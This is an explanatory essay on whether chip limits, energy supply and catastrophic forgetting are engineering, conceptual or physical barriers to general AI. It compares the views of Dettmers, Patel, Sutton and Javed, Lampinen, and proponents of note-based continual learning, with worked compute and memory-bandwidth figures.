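# Are hardware, energy and catastrophic forgetting engineering or conceptual barriers to general AI?

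## The three claimed barriers, and what makes a problem engineering or conceptual

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. People have long disputed whether today's methods can lead to it, and three obstacles come up in almost every version of the argument. Computing hardware may stop improving fast enough. The electricity that large AI systems use may run short or cost too much. And neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Some people think these are ordinary technical problems that money and steady refinement will solve. Others think that at least one of them will remain until someone has a new idea, or that physics will halt progress regardless of new ideas.

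### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Text enters the network as numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds the products and passes on a result, until the network produces an output. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of parameters and sometimes a trillion or more.

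The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from a news site about AI, explains. Training changes them. For a language model the exercise is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that already exists. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The network receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software looks up the probability of "chocolate", the word that really came next, and takes its negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6, and complete certainty would give zero. The average over all N tokens in the text is the loss:

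loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The software then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

Then it repeats this with further batches of text until the loss has fallen a long way. Each step adjusts the weights to fit only the current batch, and nothing in the basic procedure protects what earlier steps stored in them.

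Pretraining, the first and longest stage, runs this loop on a very large and varied body of data. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes most of the other techniques in modern AI as ways to harness the resulting model in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on narrower data, such as example answers to users' questions. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

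A trained model's weights normally stay fixed during inference, when the model is run to produce answers. A user who corrects a chatbot therefore doesn't change its weights. Transformer points out that when a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, it is looking up notes in a separate database. In ordinary practice, then, a model stops learning, in the sense of changing its weights, before it is released to the public.

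### The size of a training run

Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second.

In July 2026, Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* put a recent frontier training run at about 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, that would take about 400 million years. The guide comes from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks computing in AI. Epoch AI's largest estimate, which the statistics site Our World in Data reported in December 2026, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. At the same rate, that would take everyone on Earth nearly four billion years.

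These numbers are less certain than they look. Most leading companies keep the size of their runs secret, so Epoch AI estimates it from the model's design and data, or from the number of chips, the length of the run and a guess at how fully the chips were used. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists the margins of error. The best grade of estimate may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the worst by a factor of 31. Even on the best grade, Astra's run could have been anywhere from 3 × 10²⁶ to nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The totals also cover only the final run, and Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release.

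A bigger training run does not always produce a better model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company attributes this to rapid improvement in its algorithms. The amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, and anyone who argues that a shortage of computing will halt progress has to account for that.

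### The three claims

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Those who see hardware as a barrier argue that the growth behind AI's progress so far will end before general intelligence arrives, because transistors cannot shrink forever and memory and wiring already limit chips.

The claim about energy is that power stations and grids cannot expand fast enough to meet AI's demand. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, and by mid-2026 AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Ostrovsky compares to the peak demand of New York state. A bolder version of the claim is that current methods are the wrong approach altogether, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

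Catastrophic forgetting differs from the hardware and energy barriers because it concerns how networks learn, and it would remain even if chips and electricity were free. New training changes the same weights that hold old knowledge, so old abilities can collapse. This makes it hard for a model to learn a job over months, as a new employee would. Transformer reports that many researchers regard the lack of this kind of learning as a big roadblock to general AI, and perhaps the biggest.

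### Engineering problem, conceptual problem, physical limit

An obstacle is an engineering problem if known methods can remove it, given more resources or refinement, at a foreseeable cost. It is a conceptual problem if no known method can remove it at any affordable scale, so removing it requires a new idea. It is a physical limit if neither money nor new ideas can remove it, because of the laws of physics or the limits of what anyone can manufacture.

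Physical limits are the easiest to recognise because we can calculate them. No signal travels faster than light, so a message between two chips a kilometre apart takes at least 3.3 microseconds, however much anyone spends. But such a limit stops general AI only if general AI would have to exceed it, which is usually harder to establish than the limit itself.

The usual sign of an engineering problem is steady improvement as spending rises. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. But it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone looking at the data in early 2024 could have concluded that progress had stalled.

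A plateau despite heavy spending is the corresponding sign of a conceptual problem, and it can mislead in the same way. In late 2024 the press reported that scaling, or training ever larger models on ever more data, had stopped working. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this when it came out to general disappointment in February 2025, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls. OpenAI has since published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

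Progress in pretraining did slow for a while, but the slowdown ended, and models kept improving in the meantime. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Radar Digital attributes the gain to reinforcement learning. Progress from a method can level off because the method is exhausted or because developers have turned to something else.

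If OpenAI ended the slow stretch simply by buying more computing power, pretraining had an engineering problem. If someone had to find a better way to train, the critics of 2024 were at least partly right about what was missing. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Raschka says he would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP.

These definitions depend heavily on the words "foreseeable" and "affordable". Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Chips are getting cheaper far more slowly, so most of the growth in computing comes from higher spending. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost by about 500. A method can keep working and still fail the affordability test if the next step costs more than anyone will pay.

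A developer can avoid forgetting by retraining the model from scratch on all the old and new data. A large developer can afford to do this occasionally. Doing it every day for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, nearly forty times Astra's whole run, and would produce one shared model with nothing in its weights specific to any user or workplace. Other methods need less compute, and much of the dispute is about whether they are good enough. This example shows only that whether forgetting is solved depends on how often the model must learn, and for how many people.

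A problem is hard to classify when an idea for solving it exists but nobody has shown that the idea works at scale. In November 2025 Google published Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to preserve the old. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, against an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the tests did not cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less.

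Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, finds the same uncertainty in the field as a whole. A combination of existing techniques might be enough, with a model writing notes, looking them up when they are useful, and later being trained on their contents. Such combinations are often held back because updating a model's weights frequently, or differently for each user, is expensive and difficult, which sounds like an engineering problem. Lampinen thinks it equally possible that something more fundamental has to change. A case like this can't be classified as engineering or conceptual until someone tests the combination at full scale, because ideas for solving it already exist but nobody has yet shown that they work.

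### Preventing, delaying and making dear

An obstacle can be real, and even permanent, without preventing general AI. If chip factories expand more slowly than developers want, general AI arrives later. If electricity is scarce, general AI may arrive on time but cost so much to run that only a few firms can use it for a few tasks. Either outcome would matter a great deal to investors and governments, but neither means that general AI is impossible. Much confusion comes from treating evidence of delay as evidence of impossibility.

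A conceptual problem likewise blocks general AI only if there is no way to get there without solving it. Lampinen considers lasting learning very important but cautions that it is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A language model may learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does and still produce new results in it.

How much an obstacle blocks AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. Definitions differ most on whether they include physical work and lasting learning. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said that the model probably marked the beginning of AGI in this sense (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). If we accept both the definition and the claim, none of the three obstacles prevented general AI, since it has begun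 to arrive with all three still in place. If the definition also includes learning on the job for years, as people do, catastrophic forgetting may still be a barrier.

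## Three views: physical limits, new ideas, or more of what already works

Experts disagree about whether computing can keep growing, and about whether bigger models, longer contexts and better notes can make up for the fact that a model stops learning.

### Dettmers: computation is physical

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for methods that let large language models run on less memory. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complains that most people who discuss general AI treat computing as abstract, when every computation happens in matter that takes up space and uses energy.

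Dettmers begins by distinguishing arithmetic from moving data. Any useful computation has to gather information from a distance and then combine it on the spot. Smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed for combining. They help much less with gathering, because the resources it needs, according to Dettmers, rise with the square of the distance. The effect is visible in an ordinary processor's caches, which are small stores of data close to the part of the chip that calculates. The three levels of cache all use the same technology, but the bigger levels are slower because more memory takes up more space and the data has farther to travel. Chip designers have responded by giving memory a growing share of the silicon, until the arithmetic units take up a trivial part of it. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily make a chip with extremely fast arithmetic, but no memory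 could supply it with numbers fast enough to make the speed useful.

Dettmers then turns to the software, where he finds little room for improvement. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which alternates two operations. Attention gathers relevant information from elsewhere in the text, and a small network then processes it. Any computation must gather information and process it, and the transformer does both in about the simplest way available, so Dettmers regards it as close to physically optimal. Researchers can still refine it, but he expects each refinement to bring less than the one before.

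He thinks animals ran into the same kind of limit. He says the number of neurons in a primate can be predicted almost exactly from the calories it eats. Cooking let humans feed a bigger brain. But a pregnant woman has to feed her fetus as well as herself, and he argues that her gut could not absorb enough if our brains were any larger. If he is right, energy already limits human intelligence. He believes digital computers are close to a similar limit.

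Dettmers's next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources in almost every field. Each further improvement of the same size needs several times the resources of the last. This is partly because resources take up physical space and interfere with one another, and partly because ideas in a mature field overlap. Two unrelated ideas can multiply each other's effect, but a second way of refining attention mostly repeats existing gains. He cites physics as a warning. Individuals once made great advances in the field, but experiments that cost billions now mostly rule theories out.

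For AI, the rule looks roughly like this:

ability = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

Every tenfold increase in computing raises ability by the same amount. If chips become ten times better value in the time it takes to make one such gain, each gain costs the same as the last, and progress looks easy. If chips stop improving, the next four gains cost 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times today's bill. Dettmers thinks better chips used to offset the growing need for computing in this way but no longer do.

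Dettmers's evidence is the history of the GPU, the processor that does most AI work. He says GPUs reached their best performance for the money in about 2018, and that manufacturers have relied on one-off improvements since then. They added circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, stacked fast memory beside the processor, and cut the space for each number from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, so that a chip could move and multiply more numbers at a time. Four bits leaves little room for further halving, and Dettmers's own research on number formats convinced him that any further change would either save memory but reduce speed, or do the reverse. The remaining gains would have to come from the way chips work together in racks and data centres, and he expected those to run out in 2026 or 2027.

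Progress needs exponentially more computing, but better chips no longer provide it and spending cannot grow exponentially for long. Dettmers predicted that further improvement from scaling would become physically infeasible in one year, perhaps two. That means between December 2026 and December 2027, so his prediction is easier to check than most.

He also defines "true AGI" as able to do everything humans do, including physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. He argues that robots learn along much the same curve as language models, but that data from the physical world costs far more to collect than text. Factories already have specialised machines that are faster and more precise than a general-purpose robot would be. Many of the tasks that robots still can't do, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, are not worth much money. This half of the argument doesn't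 apply to AGI in the narrower sense of a system that can do people's intellectual work, so his case against that kind of AGI depends entirely on his premises about chips and diminishing returns.

Dettmers anticipates the objection that a very capable AI would find its own way past these limits. He replies that it would need exponentially more resources to keep improving, as everyone else does. It could fill gaps in what machines can do, but he doesn't think it could advance the frontier at an accelerating pace, because it could not speed up the testing and manufacture of memory chips or find a much better design than the transformer. He still expects people to use AI everywhere, as they use computers, and he thinks a country that spreads it through its economy will do better than one that pursues superintelligence. He also warns the largest developers that their data centres could become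 a liability if clever software turns out to matter more than scale.

### Patel: a worker who never learns the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, became pessimistic about the near future for a different reason. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build tools to help him produce the show. He asked models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and write essays with him, passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the models didn't improve with practice, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what audiences liked.

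He argued from this that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. A language model may do a task better than the average person at first, but it does not improve with months of experience, and an employer cannot give it the broad feedback that a person would absorb. He concluded that a model can do many of the tasks in a job but cannot do the job as a whole.

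Patel considers the obvious substitutes, such as having the user write better instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel argues that no child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

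A model can also keep a running summary of its work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, did this when a session grew too long. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, but someone has to build a practice environment for every small part of the job, something Patel's editors never needed.

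He conceded that models do learn within a session. When he rewrote their bad paragraphs and showed them the result, their suggestions became good after about four paragraphs. By the end of the session, the models had lost all of that understanding.

Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but he thought seven years was a long time, since GPT-1 was only seven years old. He expected a solution to matter enormously because copies of one model could then work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned. The result might soon amount to superintelligence, even if nobody improved the algorithm again.

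Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. By then they were paying a whole industry of suppliers to build environments in which models practiced tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel called this "pre-baking" skills. He reasoned that if models will soon be able to learn such skills on the job, as people do with new software, the money is wasted, and if they won't, general AI is not close.

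One answer is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools but thought it didn't apply to most of what a job involves. He recalled a dinner at which a biologist described part of her work, which was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this reply illustrated the problem, because nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for each of the hundred small judgements in an ordinary working day. In his view, human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks without one.

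Patel read robotics in the same way. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he reasoned that the hardware must already be good enough for a lot of useful work. If developers need recordings from a thousand homes before a robot can pick up dishes, they lack a learner as efficient as a person. Dettmers treats the cost of that data as a fact about the physical world, while Patel attributes it to a bad way of learning that a better algorithm could fix.

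He also did not think that more reinforcement learning would make up for the missing ability. Pretraining had improved smoothly and predictably as computing grew by many orders of magnitude, but nobody had published a comparable trend for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that it might take a million times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from one past generation of GPT.

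In the December essay, Patel also made his forecast more gradual. He expected some company to release a feature in 2026 that it would call continual learning, and he thought the feature would count as progress. He thought continual learning at a human level might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the text it is given. GPT-3 made that ability famous in 2020, and developers were still improving it five years later.

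Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, but he no longer expects this to hold back progress for long. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for general AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He now thinks that models will soon be as good as the best people at AI research and will then make years of progress in a single year. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that the lack of basic learning abilities still makes models less productive, and that anyone who thinks GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work has a naive idea of what jobs consist of.

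Others have identified similar gaps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he considered this fundamental. A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, said on the same podcast that AGI was still a decade away, though he thought the remaining problems were tractable.

### Sutton and Javed: a world too big to learn in advance

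Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed go further than Patel by offering a theory of why a mind must keep learning and a proposal for how a network could do it. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and Javed is his former student at the University of Alberta. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that Sutton had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. He and Javed called the new company Oak Lab.

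Their starting point is the big world hypothesis, which Javed defined in a talk summarized by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. The hypothesis is that for many problems the world is "multiple orders of magnitude larger ...", where an agent is anything that acts and learns. Such an agent has no room to represent the best possible way of behaving, or even a full account of how good each situation is, so it has to use approximations.

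In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls the big world hypothesis obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that neither of the two largest AI systems in existence could fully model the other, since each would be as complex as the system trying to model it. A bigger computer doesn't help, because other people can have bigger computers too. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the idea by treating the agent as a computation running inside the world it is trying to learn about, so the agent remains too small to model that world fully, whatever its capacity.

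Sutton argues that learning can therefore never finish. A courier who can remember only a thousand of a city's hundred thousand streets does best to learn the streets where she is working now and relearn when her round changes. No fixed choice of a thousand streets, however carefully made, would serve her as well. An agent in a big world is always in this position. Its approximations have to suit the part of the world it is in, so they have to change when the agent moves or the world changes.

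The example also shows that a limited agent has to give up some of what it knows. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because everything they know about walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains have discarded something that was true for twenty years but is no longer true, and he wants machines to be able to do the same. On this account, catastrophic forgetting is harmful because a network loses things it still needs.

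Large language models fail this test because their weights don't change after release. Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that has stopped learning. He calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but he estimates that fluent use of language is a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, and he thinks the models' success with it has led people to mistake it for all of intelligence.

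Developers usually extend a model's abilities by training it on more data, and when human writing runs short, they generate artificial data. Sutton calls this a big mistake because any program that generates data describes a small, simplified world that will differ from the real one. Javed adds that a person still has to decide which artificial data is worth having. For example, building a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does, requires an expert who already understands the problem well enough to write the simulator, unless the drone can learn from its own flights.

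Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, and that this had worked. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, compared them with real roads and corrected them repeatedly, so it was the engineers who were learning from experience. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator and correct it whenever its predictions fail.

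Catastrophic forgetting is an obstacle to all this. Javed says that the obvious method, updating the whole model after each new example, badly damages its earlier knowledge. The company behind Cursor, a programming tool, avoids this by collecting data from many users and making one large update. But this requires a large user base, and no user gets a model that has learned their own work.

Sutton nevertheless describes forgetting as "totally curable". His cure has two parts. In ordinary training, all the weights share one step size, or a fixed formula sets it. Sutton would give each weight i a step size of its own, αᵢ, which the network also learns:

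new weightᵢ = old weightᵢ − (αᵢ × slopeᵢ)

If one weight has a step size of 0.1 and another 0.0001, the same slope moves the second a thousandth as far. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would hardly disturb the knowledge in them, while a few could still change quickly. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, says that the network would learn its step sizes by "online cross-validation". This means that each new example is used first to test whether earlier changes to a weight helped, and only then to make the next change.

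Sutton calls the second part generate and test. He thinks a network gradually loses the variety that its random starting weights give it, so his method keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and ordinary training determines which are useful. He and his colleagues published an algorithm of this kind, called continual backpropagation.

Javed says that the full solution can't be added to an existing model. A developer would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn while it learned everything else. He expects such models to perform worse than current ones at first, and he believes the large companies won't try this because they have products to sell and can't accept a period in which their models get worse.

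When Huang asked whether the gap might be one of infrastructure or privacy, Javed answered that it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap". That places him and Sutton among those who say that general AI needs new ideas, but they think they already have most of the missing idea. Sutton hopes to produce far better continual learning within a couple of years and says that the whole programme is within reach. If they are right, a remedy for forgetting already exists but has yet to be tested at full scale. They have made less progress on abstraction, the ability to form useful concepts and plan with them. In Sutton's design, an agent constructs a new feature, sets itself a task based on it, learns to carry out the task, learns to predict the consequences and uses those predictions to plan. He claims only a vision of these later steps and inklings of how to do them.

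### Lampinen: the field aimed at the wrong problem

Andrew Lampinen, who studies how neural networks and people learn, thinks a solution to forgetting may have been found while specialists were working on something else. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), he argued that continual learning research had long concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problem.

For decades, researchers typically took a small network, sometimes only a few layers deep, trained it from scratch on one task after another, and watched its performance on the early tasks collapse. To prevent this, some stored old examples and mixed them into later training, a method called replay. Others identified the weights that mattered most to old tasks and kept them fixed. They all assumed that forgetting in small networks was the main obstacle and that large networks would suffer from it too.

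The way companies now train language models suggests that a network can learn from new data without wiping out what it learned earlier. The data changes drastically between pretraining and the later stages. Lampinen points out that if each stage erased what the earlier ones had taught, companies could not build working products this way.

He gives two main reasons why it works. Large networks have more room, so new learning tends to disturb old learning less. A network that has already learned a great deal also forgets less than one that starts from nothing, and this advantage grows with size. Lampinen and his colleagues suspect that reduced forgetting explains much of the benefit of scale. A rare fact may appear only a few times in the training data, at long intervals. A small model forgets it between appearances, while a large model remembers it until it appears again and so ends up knowing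 more.

Standard techniques also reduce forgetting. Developers can penalise a model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, train only a small part of its weights, or make the change from one kind of data to the next more gradual. Few of these techniques count as theories of continual learning. Lampinen believes that, together with size and pretraining, they have greatly reduced forgetting in language models without eliminating it.

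He thinks the missing piece is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up a new one quickly, and the new one may deepen her understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they learn an unfamiliar field less efficiently than that training should allow. They often learn a new task well from the text in their context window, but nobody has a general method for making them retain what they learned and use it in later work.

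Partial solutions exist. Besides keeping notes, a model can work out further consequences of what it has read and train on them. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would if it had the document. Cost is the main obstacle to combining these methods, and Lampinen expects it to matter less as the models needed for a given level of performance get smaller.

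He has a serious reservation, however. Current models have a hard boundary between the text they are reading, which they can learn from at once, and their weights, which change only in separate training runs. Brains have no such boundary, since the connections between neurons change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memory for events works within a minute and also over years. Learning may become cumulative only when systems like these cooperate across every timescale. If so, developers would have to remove the boundary, and no amount of note-taking or occasional retraining would be a substitute.

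### Notes in place of new weights

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that notes are enough to make a model behave as if it had learned from experience. "Prosaic" here means without any theoretical breakthrough. It concedes that nobody can yet train a day's experience into one copy of a model without causing forgetting or learning almost nothing.

The model works on a task with a very long context, so everything it finds out remains available to it. When it finishes, it writes a set of short memories that every later session will begin with, such as that the company prefers German. It also writes detailed documentation, which stays on disk until the model needs it.

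The essay offers some rough figures to show how long this could last. Suppose a model can hold a million tokens and needs half of them for the task in hand, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens, the space lasts:

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

On this view, the developer will have released a better model by then. The new model inherits the notes, shortens them and moves some into the documentation, and its context may be longer. If the model adds only 1,000 tokens a day, which still seems more than enough for facts it must always have available, the space lasts 500 days.

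Models already keep such notes, but not very well. Writing them is harder than it looks because a model has to identify which parts of its knowledge a fresh copy would lack and predict how that copy will interpret the notes. The essay suggests training this skill directly. One copy does a task and writes notes, other copies use the notes on similar and unrelated tasks, and the software rewards the combined result, minus a small penalty for length. The unrelated tasks teach a model when to ignore its notes. The scheme is only a sketch, and nobody had run it when the essay appeared.

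The essay concedes that notes only give a model information, and that any gain in its general intelligence has to wait for the next release. But it argues that if the gap between releases shrank from fifty days to a day and then to an hour, the arrangement would be functionally the same as continual learning. Frozen weights also have advantages. A company with its own altered copy of a model would have to repeat the training at every new release. Transformer adds that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself after every conversation.

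Two replies to Patel defend known methods on other grounds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's June essay that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree and says both are shrinking. A reader of the December essay replied that Patel should consider all the copies of a model together. They might need a thousand times more data than a person to learn a job, but tens of thousands of them would be gathering it at once, so as a group they could still learn faster.

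Anyone who relies on known methods also needs computing power to keep growing, and so has to reject Dettmers's account of hardware. The computer scientist Dan Fu rejects it, arguing that developers still leave much of their chips' speed unused. But someone can expect engineering to bring further progress without expecting superintelligence. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman at programming large groups of GPUs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier to run but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature".

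### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to seven questions.

1. **Can chips and memory supply much more computing?** Dettmers's whole case depends on the answer. Patel also wrote in 2025 that the computing used for training could not go on growing more than fourfold a year beyond 2030. Sutton thinks computers are already fast enough to make his programme realistic.

2. **Can enough electricity be supplied?** Patel named power as one of the things that would end the growth. If he is right, the people who rely on scale have until about 2030 to get what they need from it.

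3. **What does the brain's low power consumption prove?** Oak Lab takes 20 watts as a target that better algorithms and hardware could reach. Dettmers draws almost the opposite lesson from biology, that energy sets a ceiling on any mind.

4. **Why do networks forget, and why can they stop learning?** Sutton and Javed blame the training algorithm. Lampinen suspects that much of the trouble came from studying small networks that started from nothing.

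5. **Do larger models forget less?** If forgetting keeps shrinking as models grow, more computing is itself a partial cure, and the fate of the hardware matters twice over.

6. **Can a model go on learning after its release?** Patel's saxophone students suggest that some skills won't go into notes at all. The forum essay's answer is that models have so far been poor at writing notes and at reading them.

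7. **Can a model with fixed weights be generally intelligent?** Sutton finds the idea absurd. Lampinen thinks a model may not need lasting learning to reach any particular goal, and Patel's new forecast assumes that models can transform AI research before they have it.

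## Can chips and memory supply much more computing?

Developers can get more computing mainly by buying more or better chips, storing numbers in fewer bits so that each chip handles more of them, or using more of the speed their chips already have. They can also train for longer, but a model that takes over a year to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

AI developers have so far increased the computing used in training runs mostly by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for about three quarters of the growth in computing on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from getting more computing per dollar. Dettmers expects better chips to contribute almost nothing from now on, in which case nearly all further growth would have to come from higher spending.

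### Waiting for memory

An AI chip does its arithmetic on one piece of silicon and reads the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory beside it. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022, and people still count AI computing in "H100-equivalents". According to Baseten's *3.2 GPU Architecture Generations*, the H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its memory holds 80 gigabytes and delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second.

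Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. To produce one token for one user, it has to read every weight and use it in one multiplication and one addition:

time to fetch the weights = 70 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 21 milliseconds

time to do the arithmetic = 2 × 70 × 10⁹ FLOP ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) ≈ 0.07 milliseconds

Fetching takes about 300 times as long as calculating. The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their speed would make the chip hardly any faster. Faster memory helps much more. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it could produce this user's tokens 43% faster.

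The usual remedy is to serve many users at once. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token, so with about 300 users the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. But the chip also has to store data from each user's conversation, and this model leaves only 10 gigabytes free for that. Operators can make room by spreading a large model over many chips, but this is economical only if they have enough users to keep all those chips busy. Dettmers thinks this need for many users is why freely downloadable models have had less impact than people expected, although he believes better software could fix it. Memory is less of a problem in training because the chips process many tokens together.

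Hennessy (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that doing many things in parallel hides the delay before data arrives but does not increase the amount that can arrive each second.

Memory is falling further behind arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares 102 GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Among the fastest GPUs of each year, speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 69% a year, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, grew by only 30%. At those rates, the number of users needed to keep the arithmetic circuits busy doubles about every 2.6 years. Across all 102 GPUs, arithmetic per dollar improved by 41% a year and bandwidth per dollar by only 8%, so bandwidth per dollar takes about nine years to double. These figures support Dettmers's argument that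 moving data is harder to improve than arithmetic.

### Did chips peak in 2018?

Dettmers says GPUs reached their best value for money around 2018. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that by the late 2010s the cost of a transistor was no longer falling as fast as before. Since then, more of the gains have come from specialised designs and new ways of stacking and joining chips.

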